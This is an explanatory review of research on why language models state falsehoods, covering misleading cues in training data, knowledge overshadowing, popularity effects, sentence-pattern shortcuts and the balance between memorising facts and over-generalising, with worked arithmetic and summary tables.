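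The evidence about the newest models is less direct. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), a person faces the camera but looks to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models said in all three attempts that the person was looking towards the viewer. *HumanSightBench* suggests that the models inferred eye contact from the direction of the head, but it does not establish the cause or how common such errors are. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests 18 current models on questions that people find easy, about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. That category covers much more than misleading context, which may account for only a small part of it.

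## How misleading cues produce false statements in language models

Language models can rely on misleading cues in text, much as an image classifier can rely on the grass behind a cow to identify the cow. Many people whose surnames end in "-kov" come from Russia, so a language model asked where an unfamiliar Petkov was born may name a Russian city, even if this Petkov was born in Bulgaria.

### Single words and shared words

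Researchers first studied such cues in text classifiers, using a task called natural language inference. A classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simple classifier could often predict the correct label from the second sentence alone. It labelled 67% of the pairs correctly in SNLI, a widely used collection, and about 53% in MultiNLI, a more varied one. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

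The cues came from the paid workers who wrote the sentences. They read a sentence, such as a photo caption, and had to write one true, one false and one undecided sentence to go with it. A quick way to write a false sentence is to add a negative, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the captions described dogs. For true sentences, the workers often replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

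Better classifiers, which read both sentences, seemed to use the same cues. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that the one-sentence classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, some of which may simply have been harder.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested a different cue, the overlap between the two sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could get this right by checking that every important word in the second sentence appears in the first, but the same rule gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 pairs fitted the rule and only 261 broke it. The researchers wrote thousands of new pairs, half of which broke this rule or one of two similar ones. On the rule-breaking pairs, four classifiers trained on MultiNLI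 mostly scored below 10%, when guessing would score 50%. One of the four, BERT, then a leading language model, scored 0% on pairs that only swapped who did what to whom. Adding pairs of this kind to the training data reduced the problem.

Language models leave similar cues when they write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could label much of this machine-written data from the second sentence alone. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models share some of these cues.

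*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tests one remedy, which is to give less weight to training examples whose label can be guessed from the second sentence alone. Accuracy on SNLI was only 0.2 percentage points higher with this change, but the test pairs contain the same cues, so this score is a poor measure of whether the remedy worked.

### The surname experiment

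A classifier has to choose one of three labels, while a language model can give thousands of different answers or say that it doesn't know. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how a misleading cue affects these answers. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They then linked surnames to particular values, such as a certain birth city. With probability ρ, a person got the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the researchers drew one at random from all possible values. The surname is therefore uninformative when ρ = 0 and fully determines the value when ρ = 1.

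Wang and colleagues first trained the models on 50 differently worded profiles of each of 10,000 people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about 5,000 of those people. To teach the models to answer "I don't know", they mixed in questions about people who appeared in none of the profiles. They then tested the models on people from the profiles and on a separate group of unknown people with similar names.

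As ρ rose, the models became less accurate about people in their training data and declined fewer questions about people absent from it. Models with about 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

More detailed tests on a mid-sized model explain why a model would appear to forget what it knows and also answer more questions about what it doesn't. The strong cue seems to have made it harder for the model to tell known people from unknown ones. When it failed on someone it had read about, it almost always said "I don't know", even though it could have answered. Nearly all its false statements were about unknown people, where it answered instead of declining.

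Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the false answers automatically. They used several measures of how uncertain the model was about its words, a score computed from its internal attention patterns, and a linear probe on its hidden states. In one test, they changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the profiles to create people who did not exist. They then asked the model where the real and invented people were born and checked how well each method separated the two groups. All the methods did worse as ρ rose, and most were of little use at ρ = 0.9.

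Telling apart two people whose names differ only in the middle name is hard, but the researchers found a similar decline with entirely new names. They ran this test on SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that they trained further on the invented profiles and ordinary web text.

### Why the errors look like knowledge

Some arithmetic shows why a strong cue makes errors hard to detect. Suppose there are 100 possible birth cities. For someone the model has never read about, the best guess is the city that goes with the surname, and the probability that this guess is right is

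$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{100}$$

The second term is there because a random draw will sometimes pick the surname's city anyway. A calibrated model would give its best guess the same probability:

| Strength of the cue (ρ) | Probability of the best guess | Chance that two sampled answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 81% |

If the model assigns a probability close to 100% to cities it has learned, a filter can easily catch its guesses at ρ = 0, because their probability is only 1%. At ρ = 0.9 the guesses have a probability of 90%, which is much closer to that of the learned cities. Real models are less than certain about many facts they have learned, so the filter will mistake some of those facts for guesses. Asking the model twice doesn't help much either, because it would usually repeat the same city.

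About one unknown person in ten was born in a city that doesn't match their surname. For each of these people, the model gives the wrong city with 90% confidence. It is still perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

The cue also reduces the benefit of memorising the birth cities of people who fit the pattern. If the model knows nothing about a person, its loss on their birth city is log 100, or about 4.6. At ρ = 0.9, the surname alone reduces this to about 0.10 for people who fit the pattern, so memorising their cities hardly lowers it further. For exceptions, the surname raises the loss to about 6.9, so training pushes the model strongly to learn them, but only those that appear in the training text.

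A strong cue also makes guesses more accurate. A model that had to name a city for every unknown person would be wrong 99% of the time at ρ = 0 but only about 10% of the time at ρ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues' detection tests do not reflect this benefit, because the unknown people have no true birth city and every answer about them counts as a hallucination. In ordinary use, many such guesses would be correct. A strong cue probably does the most harm when the model would otherwise have said "I don't know", and to people who don't fit the pattern.

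### A proof for simpler learners

Wang and colleagues also prove that a kernel regression model that generalises well has to make confident guesses of this kind. Kernel regression is a much simpler method than a language model, and predicts the label of a new point from the labels of similar training points.

In this setting, each example is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In some areas, called the correlation region, 99% of the labels are the same. This represents people whose surname nearly determines the answer. In the rest, called the noisy region, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so a learner can only memorise it, as with a birthday. The learner outputs a number between roughly −1 and +1, and the number's distance from 0 measures the learner's confidence. A detector flags any output whose confidence is below a fixed threshold as a possible hallucination.

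The ideal learner for this detector would be confident about every training example and unsure about every new point whose label it can only guess. Wang and colleagues analyse three kinds of learner:

| Learner | Training examples in the noisy region | New points in the noisy region | New points in the correlation region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooths over individual examples | Unsure | Unsure | Confident |
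| Memorises examples and nothing else | Confident | Unsure | Unsure |
| Memorises examples and also generalises | Confident | Unsure | Confident |

A model that only memorises makes detection easy because it assigns high confidence only to examples it has seen. But it is useless on new examples, even where a simple rule would be right 99% of the time.

A learner that memorises and generalises is the closest of the three to a language model. The best prediction for a new point is the average label in its area. In the correlation region this is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or −0.98 where most labels are negative, and in the noisy region it is 0. A learner that generalises well has to come close to these averages. On average over possible training sets, and for nearly all new points x, its output f(x) satisfies

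$$|f(x)| \geq 0.98 - \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}} \;\text{ (correlation region)}, \qquad |f(x)| \leq \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}} \;\text{ (noisy region)}$$

Here N is the number of training examples, and C and α are positive constants. As N grows, the first bound approaches 0.98. Any detector with a fixed cutoff below 0.98 will then accept the learner's guesses in the correlation region as learned facts.

The theorem extends to some very wide neural networks, which behave approximately like kernel regression. But it covers only detectors that rely on confidence, so it doesn't rule out other means of detection in language models. A model might, for example, encode whether a name appeared in its training data. Most of the guesses that the detector doesn't flag would also be right, since the rule holds for 99% of points in that region.

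### Words that appear together

Nobody can set ρ for the real world, so Wang and colleagues needed a substitute to test existing models. They used SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and measured how often the people and things in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. This measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of articles that mention both divided by the number that mention at least one. If 30 articles mention both and 600 mention at least one, the similarity is 0.05.

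Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 each question ten times, took the most common answer and sorted the questions into five groups by similarity. When similarity was higher, the models answered more consistently and rated their own confidence higher. In the two smaller models, detection methods also became less accurate as similarity rose. Most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest similarity.

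When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" has a similarity of 0.0785 to the ACM, about eight times its similarity to the Academy (0.0099). Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the ACM instead of the fact about Adve.

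That is plausible, but another explanation also fits their figures. Adve's own name has a similarity of 0.0006 with the ACM and 0.0002 with the Academy, so the model may have learned a link between her and the ACM in particular.

Co-occurrence is a rough substitute for ρ. Two names can appear together often because one is a misleading cue for the other, or because many articles state a true fact about both. In the second case, we would expect a model to be confident and correct. The SimpleQA results are consistent with the surname experiment, but they don't show how many of the models' errors came from misleading cues.

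### Knowledge overshadowing

A misleading cue can also be part of the question. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, a politician. The researchers call this "knowledge overshadowing", in which the common link between North Korea and Kim outweighs the word "singer".

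To measure the effect, they use pairs of statements that share most of their words. For example, "Happy New" should lead to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" should lead to "Day". Suppose "Happy New Year" is the more common phrase. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model says "Year" after "Happy New". The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it wrongly says "Year" after "Happy Groundhog". The relative hallucination rate is

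$$R = \frac{HR}{RR}$$

If the model outputs "Year" 80% of the time after "Happy New" and 20% of the time after "Happy Groundhog", R is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25. R measures how often the model outputs the common answer in the wrong context relative to how well it has learned that answer in the right one, so it is not an ordinary error rate.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial sentences and varied P, the number of common statements for each rare one, from 2 to 100. They found that R rose with the logarithm of P:

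$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

Here α and P_c are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. Multiplying P by ten always adds the same amount to R. If R is 0.2 when P is 5 and 0.4 when P is 50, the formula predicts 0.6 when P is 500. The pattern can't continue forever, because R is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The rare statement appeared once in each set while the number of competing statements grew, so rarity alone can't explain the rise in errors. A fact in the long tail may be hard to learn partly because few pages state it, and partly because many pages say similar things about other subjects.

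The models also gave the common answer more often when the shared part of a sentence was longer relative to the part that distinguished it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for example, "singer" is the distinguishing word and the other six are shared. In an informal test, Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, from the physics thought experiment, and asked for the probability that it was alive. GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. When they described the box at greater length but still called the cat dead, it answered 50%, as in the usual version of the puzzle.

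R also rose with the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more, which merges rare statements into common ones. These results are weak evidence about leading systems, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and the experiments used artificial sentences or small sets of invented facts. The researchers also controlled how often each statement appeared. Kandpal and colleagues, who tested models on ordinary trivia, found that larger models learned more of the rare facts.

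The formula did work in some further tests. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models trained on artificial sentences, then used it to predict the results of fine-tuning on invented facts in ordinary English, such as where an event took place. The predictions differed from the measured rates by 8% on average.

Some evidence also comes from training text that wasn't designed for an experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested an early OLMo model because they could search its training text. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The text contains trillions of words and must mention some women who work on AI, so the search probably missed many ways of describing them. The researchers give only five such prompts, too few to show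 how often this happens.

If one part of a question overshadows another, giving the neglected part more weight should help. Zhang and colleagues' method, CoDA, removes a word such as "African" from a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning and checks how the model's probabilities change. If they barely change, the model was probably ignoring the word. CoDA then scores each possible next token y by

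$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where X is the full question and X′ is the question without the word. Suppose the model gives a world-famous Canadian researcher a probability of 30% with or without "African", and a Nigerian researcher 5% with the word and 0.5% without it. The Canadian's score is 0 and the Nigerian's is about 2.3, so the method picks the Nigerian.

CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41.4% to 65.0% on one part of the researchers' own overshadowing test. This method uses no new training or search, so the model must already have had the information to answer the additional questions it got right. CoDA also did well on two public tests, but those mostly measure whether a model follows unusual instructions or a supplied document, so they provide little evidence about factual knowledge.

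### Popular wrong answers

If models answer from common associations, their wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested this with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. These are the ranges for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters:

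| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answers more popular than the right one | Wrong answers that appear with the subject more often than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 21–72% | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performers | 12–36% | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Players' birthplaces | 4–13% | 69–79% | 33–47% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular or more closely linked to the subject than right ones. The basketball results support this well, but those for films and songs are less convincing. A model that picked its answer at random from the correct answers to other questions would also pick one more popular than the right answer about half the time.

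ChatGPT, the sixth model, showed the same contrast. When this 2023 version gave the wrong birthplace, the median wrong city had articles in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. It also repeated the same cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. The pattern reversed for films, where the median wrong director had articles in only 5 languages, compared with 21 for the correct one. ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so its few errors may have concerned unusually obscure films.

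Popularity may therefore matter most when a model has learned very little about a subject. A model with no information about a player's birthplace has still learned that many players come from big cities, so a big city is a sensible guess. For a film, it may have learned enough to name someone less famous who worked on similar films.

Confidence in wrong answers also tended to be higher when they often appeared with the subject. For ChatGPT, the rank correlation between confidence in a wrong answer and how often it appeared with the subject was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after the researchers adjusted for the popularity of the subject and the answer. It was only 0.04 for basketball, perhaps because players and cities seldom appear together. Ni and colleagues note that these correlations don't show that popularity causes the confidence. They also had to use Wikipedia because they couldn't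 see the models' training text.

Right answers usually appeared with the subject even more often than wrong ones did, so counting how often the two appear together can help identify errors. Adding this count to a program that judged answers by the model's confidence alone raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. Wang and colleagues found that errors are harder to detect when the question and answer often appear together, but they included general terms such as "computer scientist", while Ni and colleagues counted links to the specific film, song or player. An answer's link to a particular person is much stronger evidence that the answer is right than its link to the person's profession, which can mislead.

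Errors of this kind also occur on well-known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined wrong answers from Llama 3 8B for which the model's internal signal about the subject was roughly as strong as for correct answers. These errors occurred mainly on popular subjects and made up only 1% of cases in the least popular group. A model may have learned enough about a famous person to give a confident but wrong answer about them, so checking only obscure subjects would miss many of these errors.

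However, models do not always choose the more famous name. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was more famous. In several of the settings where a model's knowledge did not settle the choice, it picked the more famous scientist less than half the time. One possible reason is that both names were in the question, so fame could not affect which name the model recalled. A model may also have more information about a famous scientist, which makes that person easier to rule out.

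### Sentence patterns

Even the grammar of a question can act as a cue. If most questions of a certain form in the training text are about geography, a model may learn to treat anything in that form as a geography question. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is nonsense, but its words are the same parts of speech in the same order as in the first.

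To test the idea, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. Statements about countries, for instance, always had one grammatical form, and statements about musical or film genres had another. The wording was vague on purpose, so that only the grammar indicated the type of fact. The researchers then asked for the same facts in different ways:

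| How the researchers asked | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern and wording | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Original pattern, opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Original pattern, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, different pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern from another type of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

When the researchers used a pattern that belonged to another type of fact, accuracy fell by about 40 to 55 percentage points, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The models also gave almost the same answers when the key words had the opposite meaning. Both results suggest that the models relied heavily on the pattern. But accuracy was low when the words were random, so the models needed a sentence that made some sense as well as the right grammar. The Paris example is therefore more extreme than the usual case.

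In this experiment each type of fact had a single pattern, which made the cue much stronger than in ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how strongly the wording of a question was tied to the attribute it asked about, such as a person's profession. As the link grew stronger, their models became less accurate about known people and declined fewer questions about unknown ones.

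The evidence from finished models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested several on classifying the mood of tweets. They sorted the question patterns into those a model handled correctly and those it didn't, then replaced some words with synonyms. GPT-4o scored 69% on the reworded versions of the first group and 36% on those of the second. We would expect a gap anyway, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a similar one. The researchers also call their GPT-4o results speculative, because they could not check whether its training data included these patterns. Misjudging the mood of a tweet is also not a factual error, so it remains unclear how many factual errors come from grammar alone.

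## Do models memorise too much or generalise too readily?

People often blame factual errors on overfitting, meaning that the model has memorised its training text instead of learning general patterns from it. Others think the model generalises too readily and applies a pattern to cases it doesn't fit. For example, a model may name a Russian city as the birthplace of a Bulgarian called Petkov because the surname resembles Russian ones. A developer who accepts the first explanation will try to reduce memorisation, while one who accepts the second may want more of it.

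### Why pretraining rarely overfits

Textbook overfitting usually comes from training many times on a small set of examples. In large-scale pretraining, most documents appear only once or a few times, and together they far exceed what a model can hold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, over 200 times its size.

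If a model has overfitted, its loss should be clearly lower on passages from its training text than on new ones. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text without duplicates, then tried to tell from the loss alone whether a model had seen a passage in training. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, they scored 0.96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 19 million short passages, and 0.55 when the same size of model was trained on 171 million. Their fitted formula predicts 0.5 for any model trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current models are. This result applies to the average passage, so a model could still memorise the opening of a famous speech.

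### Facts that a model can only memorise

No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model has to memorise the date or guess it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that the best possible learner memorises even examples that seem odd and useless.

Suppose data come from many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and most groups are rare. If only one of n training examples comes from a group, that group may be so rare that it will never matter again, or it may make up about one example in n, in which case it will probably come up again. The learner can't tell which, and it can answer correctly in the second case only if it has memorised the example.

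Feldman calculated how much more often a learner is wrong if it doesn't fit training examples that are the only one from their group. The calculation assumes 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, with the second most common group half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. With ten possible labels, the best learner is wrong about 15% of the time, and a learner that doesn't fit those single examples is wrong about 7 percentage points more often.

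The argument applies even to some false examples. If only one page gives a person's birthday, a learner should memorise the date because, though sometimes wrong, it is more likely to be right than any other. But if fifty other pages give the right date, memorising a different date from a single page only does harm.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any single example can affect the model, which also limits memorisation. Feldman cites a model trained this way that scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the protection. These methods also add random noise, so lost memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported the theory, but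 finds it unclear how far the mathematical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

Judged by how well they recall facts from their training text, language models memorise too few rare facts. BLOOM answered most questions about such facts incorrectly, even when its training text probably contained the answers.

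### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit records a choice between two equally likely options, so storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 365.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store in a usable form. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated the least information a model would need to state the facts as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in varied wording, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

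Morris and colleagues measured raw storage instead. They trained small models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and calculated

$$\text{bits memorised} = N S \log_2 V + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_i)$$

Here N is the number of strings, S is the number of tokens in each, V is the number of possible tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the trained model gives string i. With 64 tokens per string and 2,048 possible tokens, each string contains 704 bits. A model that has learned nothing gives every string a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴, so the two terms cancel, while a string learned perfectly gets a probability of 1 and adds the full 704 bits to the total. As the researchers added strings, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

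For a model with 7 billion parameters, these estimates give:

| What the estimate measures | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |

The facts about each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people take about 48 bits to store, not counting the name, so 14 billion bits could hold the facts about nearly 300 million of them. They estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But spread over 15 trillion tokens, even 25 billion bits is less than 0.002 bits per token. A model of this size can therefore store a great many facts but only a tiny part of its training text word for word.

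These totals are extrapolated from much smaller models, and they depend on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels instead of random strings and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The estimates also assume heavy repetition, so they are little help in predicting whether a model will store a birthday that appears on one page. Junk text in the training data can also reduce how much a model stores, especially about rarer facts. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored less by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times and by a factor of 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times.

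Tests of real models suggest that size still limits how many rare facts they learn. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on questions of varying obscurity and found that the logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Part of this link comes from the test's design, because Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one did not. Stronger evidence is that newer models were no better on Li's questions than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. We would expect this if better training methods can reduce the number of parameters a model needs to learn a skill, but not the number it needs to learn a list of unrelated facts.

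### When familiar text overrides the question

The best evidence that models memorise too much comes from prompts that closely resemble a famous text but call for a different answer. *Memo Trap*, one of the tests in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), has 936 such prompts. One asks for a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and the model must choose between "heavy" and the usual "fonder". In most model families, larger models chose the right ending less often, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, presumably because larger models had learned the sayings better.

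*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that this trend reversed in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven tests from the same contest. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on all eleven.

Newer models still make similar mistakes. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second Friday to Monday, so there was nothing left to explain. They altered 30 riddles in this way and tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones.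 All the models ran without extended reasoning, so they might do better in ordinary use.

To check whether memorisation was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it answered the altered version correctly.

That points to stored text, but it isn't conclusive. About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick. This category includes both repeating a stored solution, such as answering that the horse is called Friday, and inventing a new trick. The second mistake applies a general rule, that riddles have tricks, to a question without one.

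Puzzles with a single famous answer are easier to interpret. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant is more likely to win by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changed the problem so that switching was wrong, but several models still recommended switching. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of error across 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. More structured prompts helped, but the models still did worse than on the original puzzles.

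Facts a model has memorised can also override the data it is given. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which nine open models had to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. In some lists, the researchers had swapped names and dates for others of the same type. They told the models to use only the supplied data and keep every value exactly, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, its real date, where the data gave 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because that was before he was born.

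The stored date in this example was correct. If a user supplied a correct update, such as the name of a new mayor, the same behaviour would produce an outdated answer.

However, such cases were rare. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the sentences matched the data, altered lists scored only 0.05 points lower than true ones. One reason may be that the facts were obscure. Even the best model sorted the lists correctly into true, altered and fictional only 54% of the time, so many models probably had no memorised version that could override the data. But the large models were almost as faithful to lists they classified as altered (4.92) as to those they classified as true (4.94), which suggests that memorised facts rarely override the data when the task is simply to copy it.

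### Repeated documents

Repetition probably explains why proverbs and riddles intrude on models' answers when most text does not. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they could continue them exactly. Models trained on very little text could do this for every passage. As the amount of text grew, their success rate fell to the rate for passages they had never seen, some of which are easy to predict. The researchers had removed all duplicates, which they found essential for a fair measurement. A proverb, however, appears on thousands of pages, so a model gets many more chances to learn it word for word.

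Removing duplicates should therefore reduce intrusion, but removing every repeat may also make a model lose correct facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored twice as many bits about facts that appeared 1,000 times in training as about those that appeared 100 times, and Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by repeating some of their examples.

A common pattern can have much the same effect as a repeated text. In Zhang and colleagues' overshadowing experiments, the statements supporting the common answer differed from one another. The researchers blame over-generalisation, and their examples include altered proverbs. McKenzie and colleagues blame memorised sequences for the same kind of error. Both explanations fit, since a model that completes a proverb in the usual way could be reciting it or following a broader tendency to finish sayings as people expect.

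### Teaching new facts in fine-tuning

The textbook account of overfitting fits fine-tuning much better than pretraining, because developers often fine-tune with several passes over a small dataset. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the fine-tuning data contains facts the model has not learned, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

They first asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they classified the fact as unknown. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it had already learned.

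The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen, especially when many were unknown. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

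Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the fine-tuning set, and u is the same ratio for unknown examples. If half the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

On questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at its best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Stopping early avoided most of this drop. Removing the unknown examples also worked and barely reduced accuracy.

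Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in smaller open models and looked for its cause. Learning new facts reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on facts it had already learned by about 15 percentage points. The model might have run out of capacity to store facts, or it might have learned to answer even when it lacked the information. The new facts might also have interfered with similar old ones.

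To find out, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million realistic names, but by at most 4 after a million codes. If the model had run out of room or picked up a habit of guessing, the names and the codes should have done similar damage. It also probably had enough room, because recording which of some 200 countries each of a million places is in takes only about 8 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold 3 billion.

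Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the model takes one training step on a new place j, whose country is a. Its score for country y as the location of an old place h then changes by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_j,\, k_h \rangle$$

Here η is the size of the training step, k_j and k_h are the lists of numbers that represent the two places, and u_y and u_a are the lists that represent the two countries. ū is the average of the country lists, weighted by the model's current prediction. The angle brackets mean that we multiply the numbers in the same position and add the results, which gives a larger total for more similar lists. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the model represents Bergadena and Milan similarly. A random code does less harm because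 its representation is less similar to Milan's.

Fine-tuning on new facts thus resembles overfitting, in that accuracy on new questions falls and early stopping helps. But if this explanation is right, the damage comes from over-generalisation, because the model applies the new facts to similar names. A model that could memorise Bergadena's country without changing anything else would still locate Milan correctly.

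Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its output probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned almost as many new facts. With the same method on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, the loss from the peak fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters.

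### Separating the two causes

Memorisation better explains a wrong answer that repeats something specific and famous that would be right for a slightly different question, like the advice to switch doors in the altered Monty Hall problem. If the answer fits a pattern but no particular text states it, the model more likely applied a general rule. It might, for example, name Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the largest city, or say that an obscure basketball player was born in a big city. DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday fit neither description well, and memorising the right date would have prevented them.

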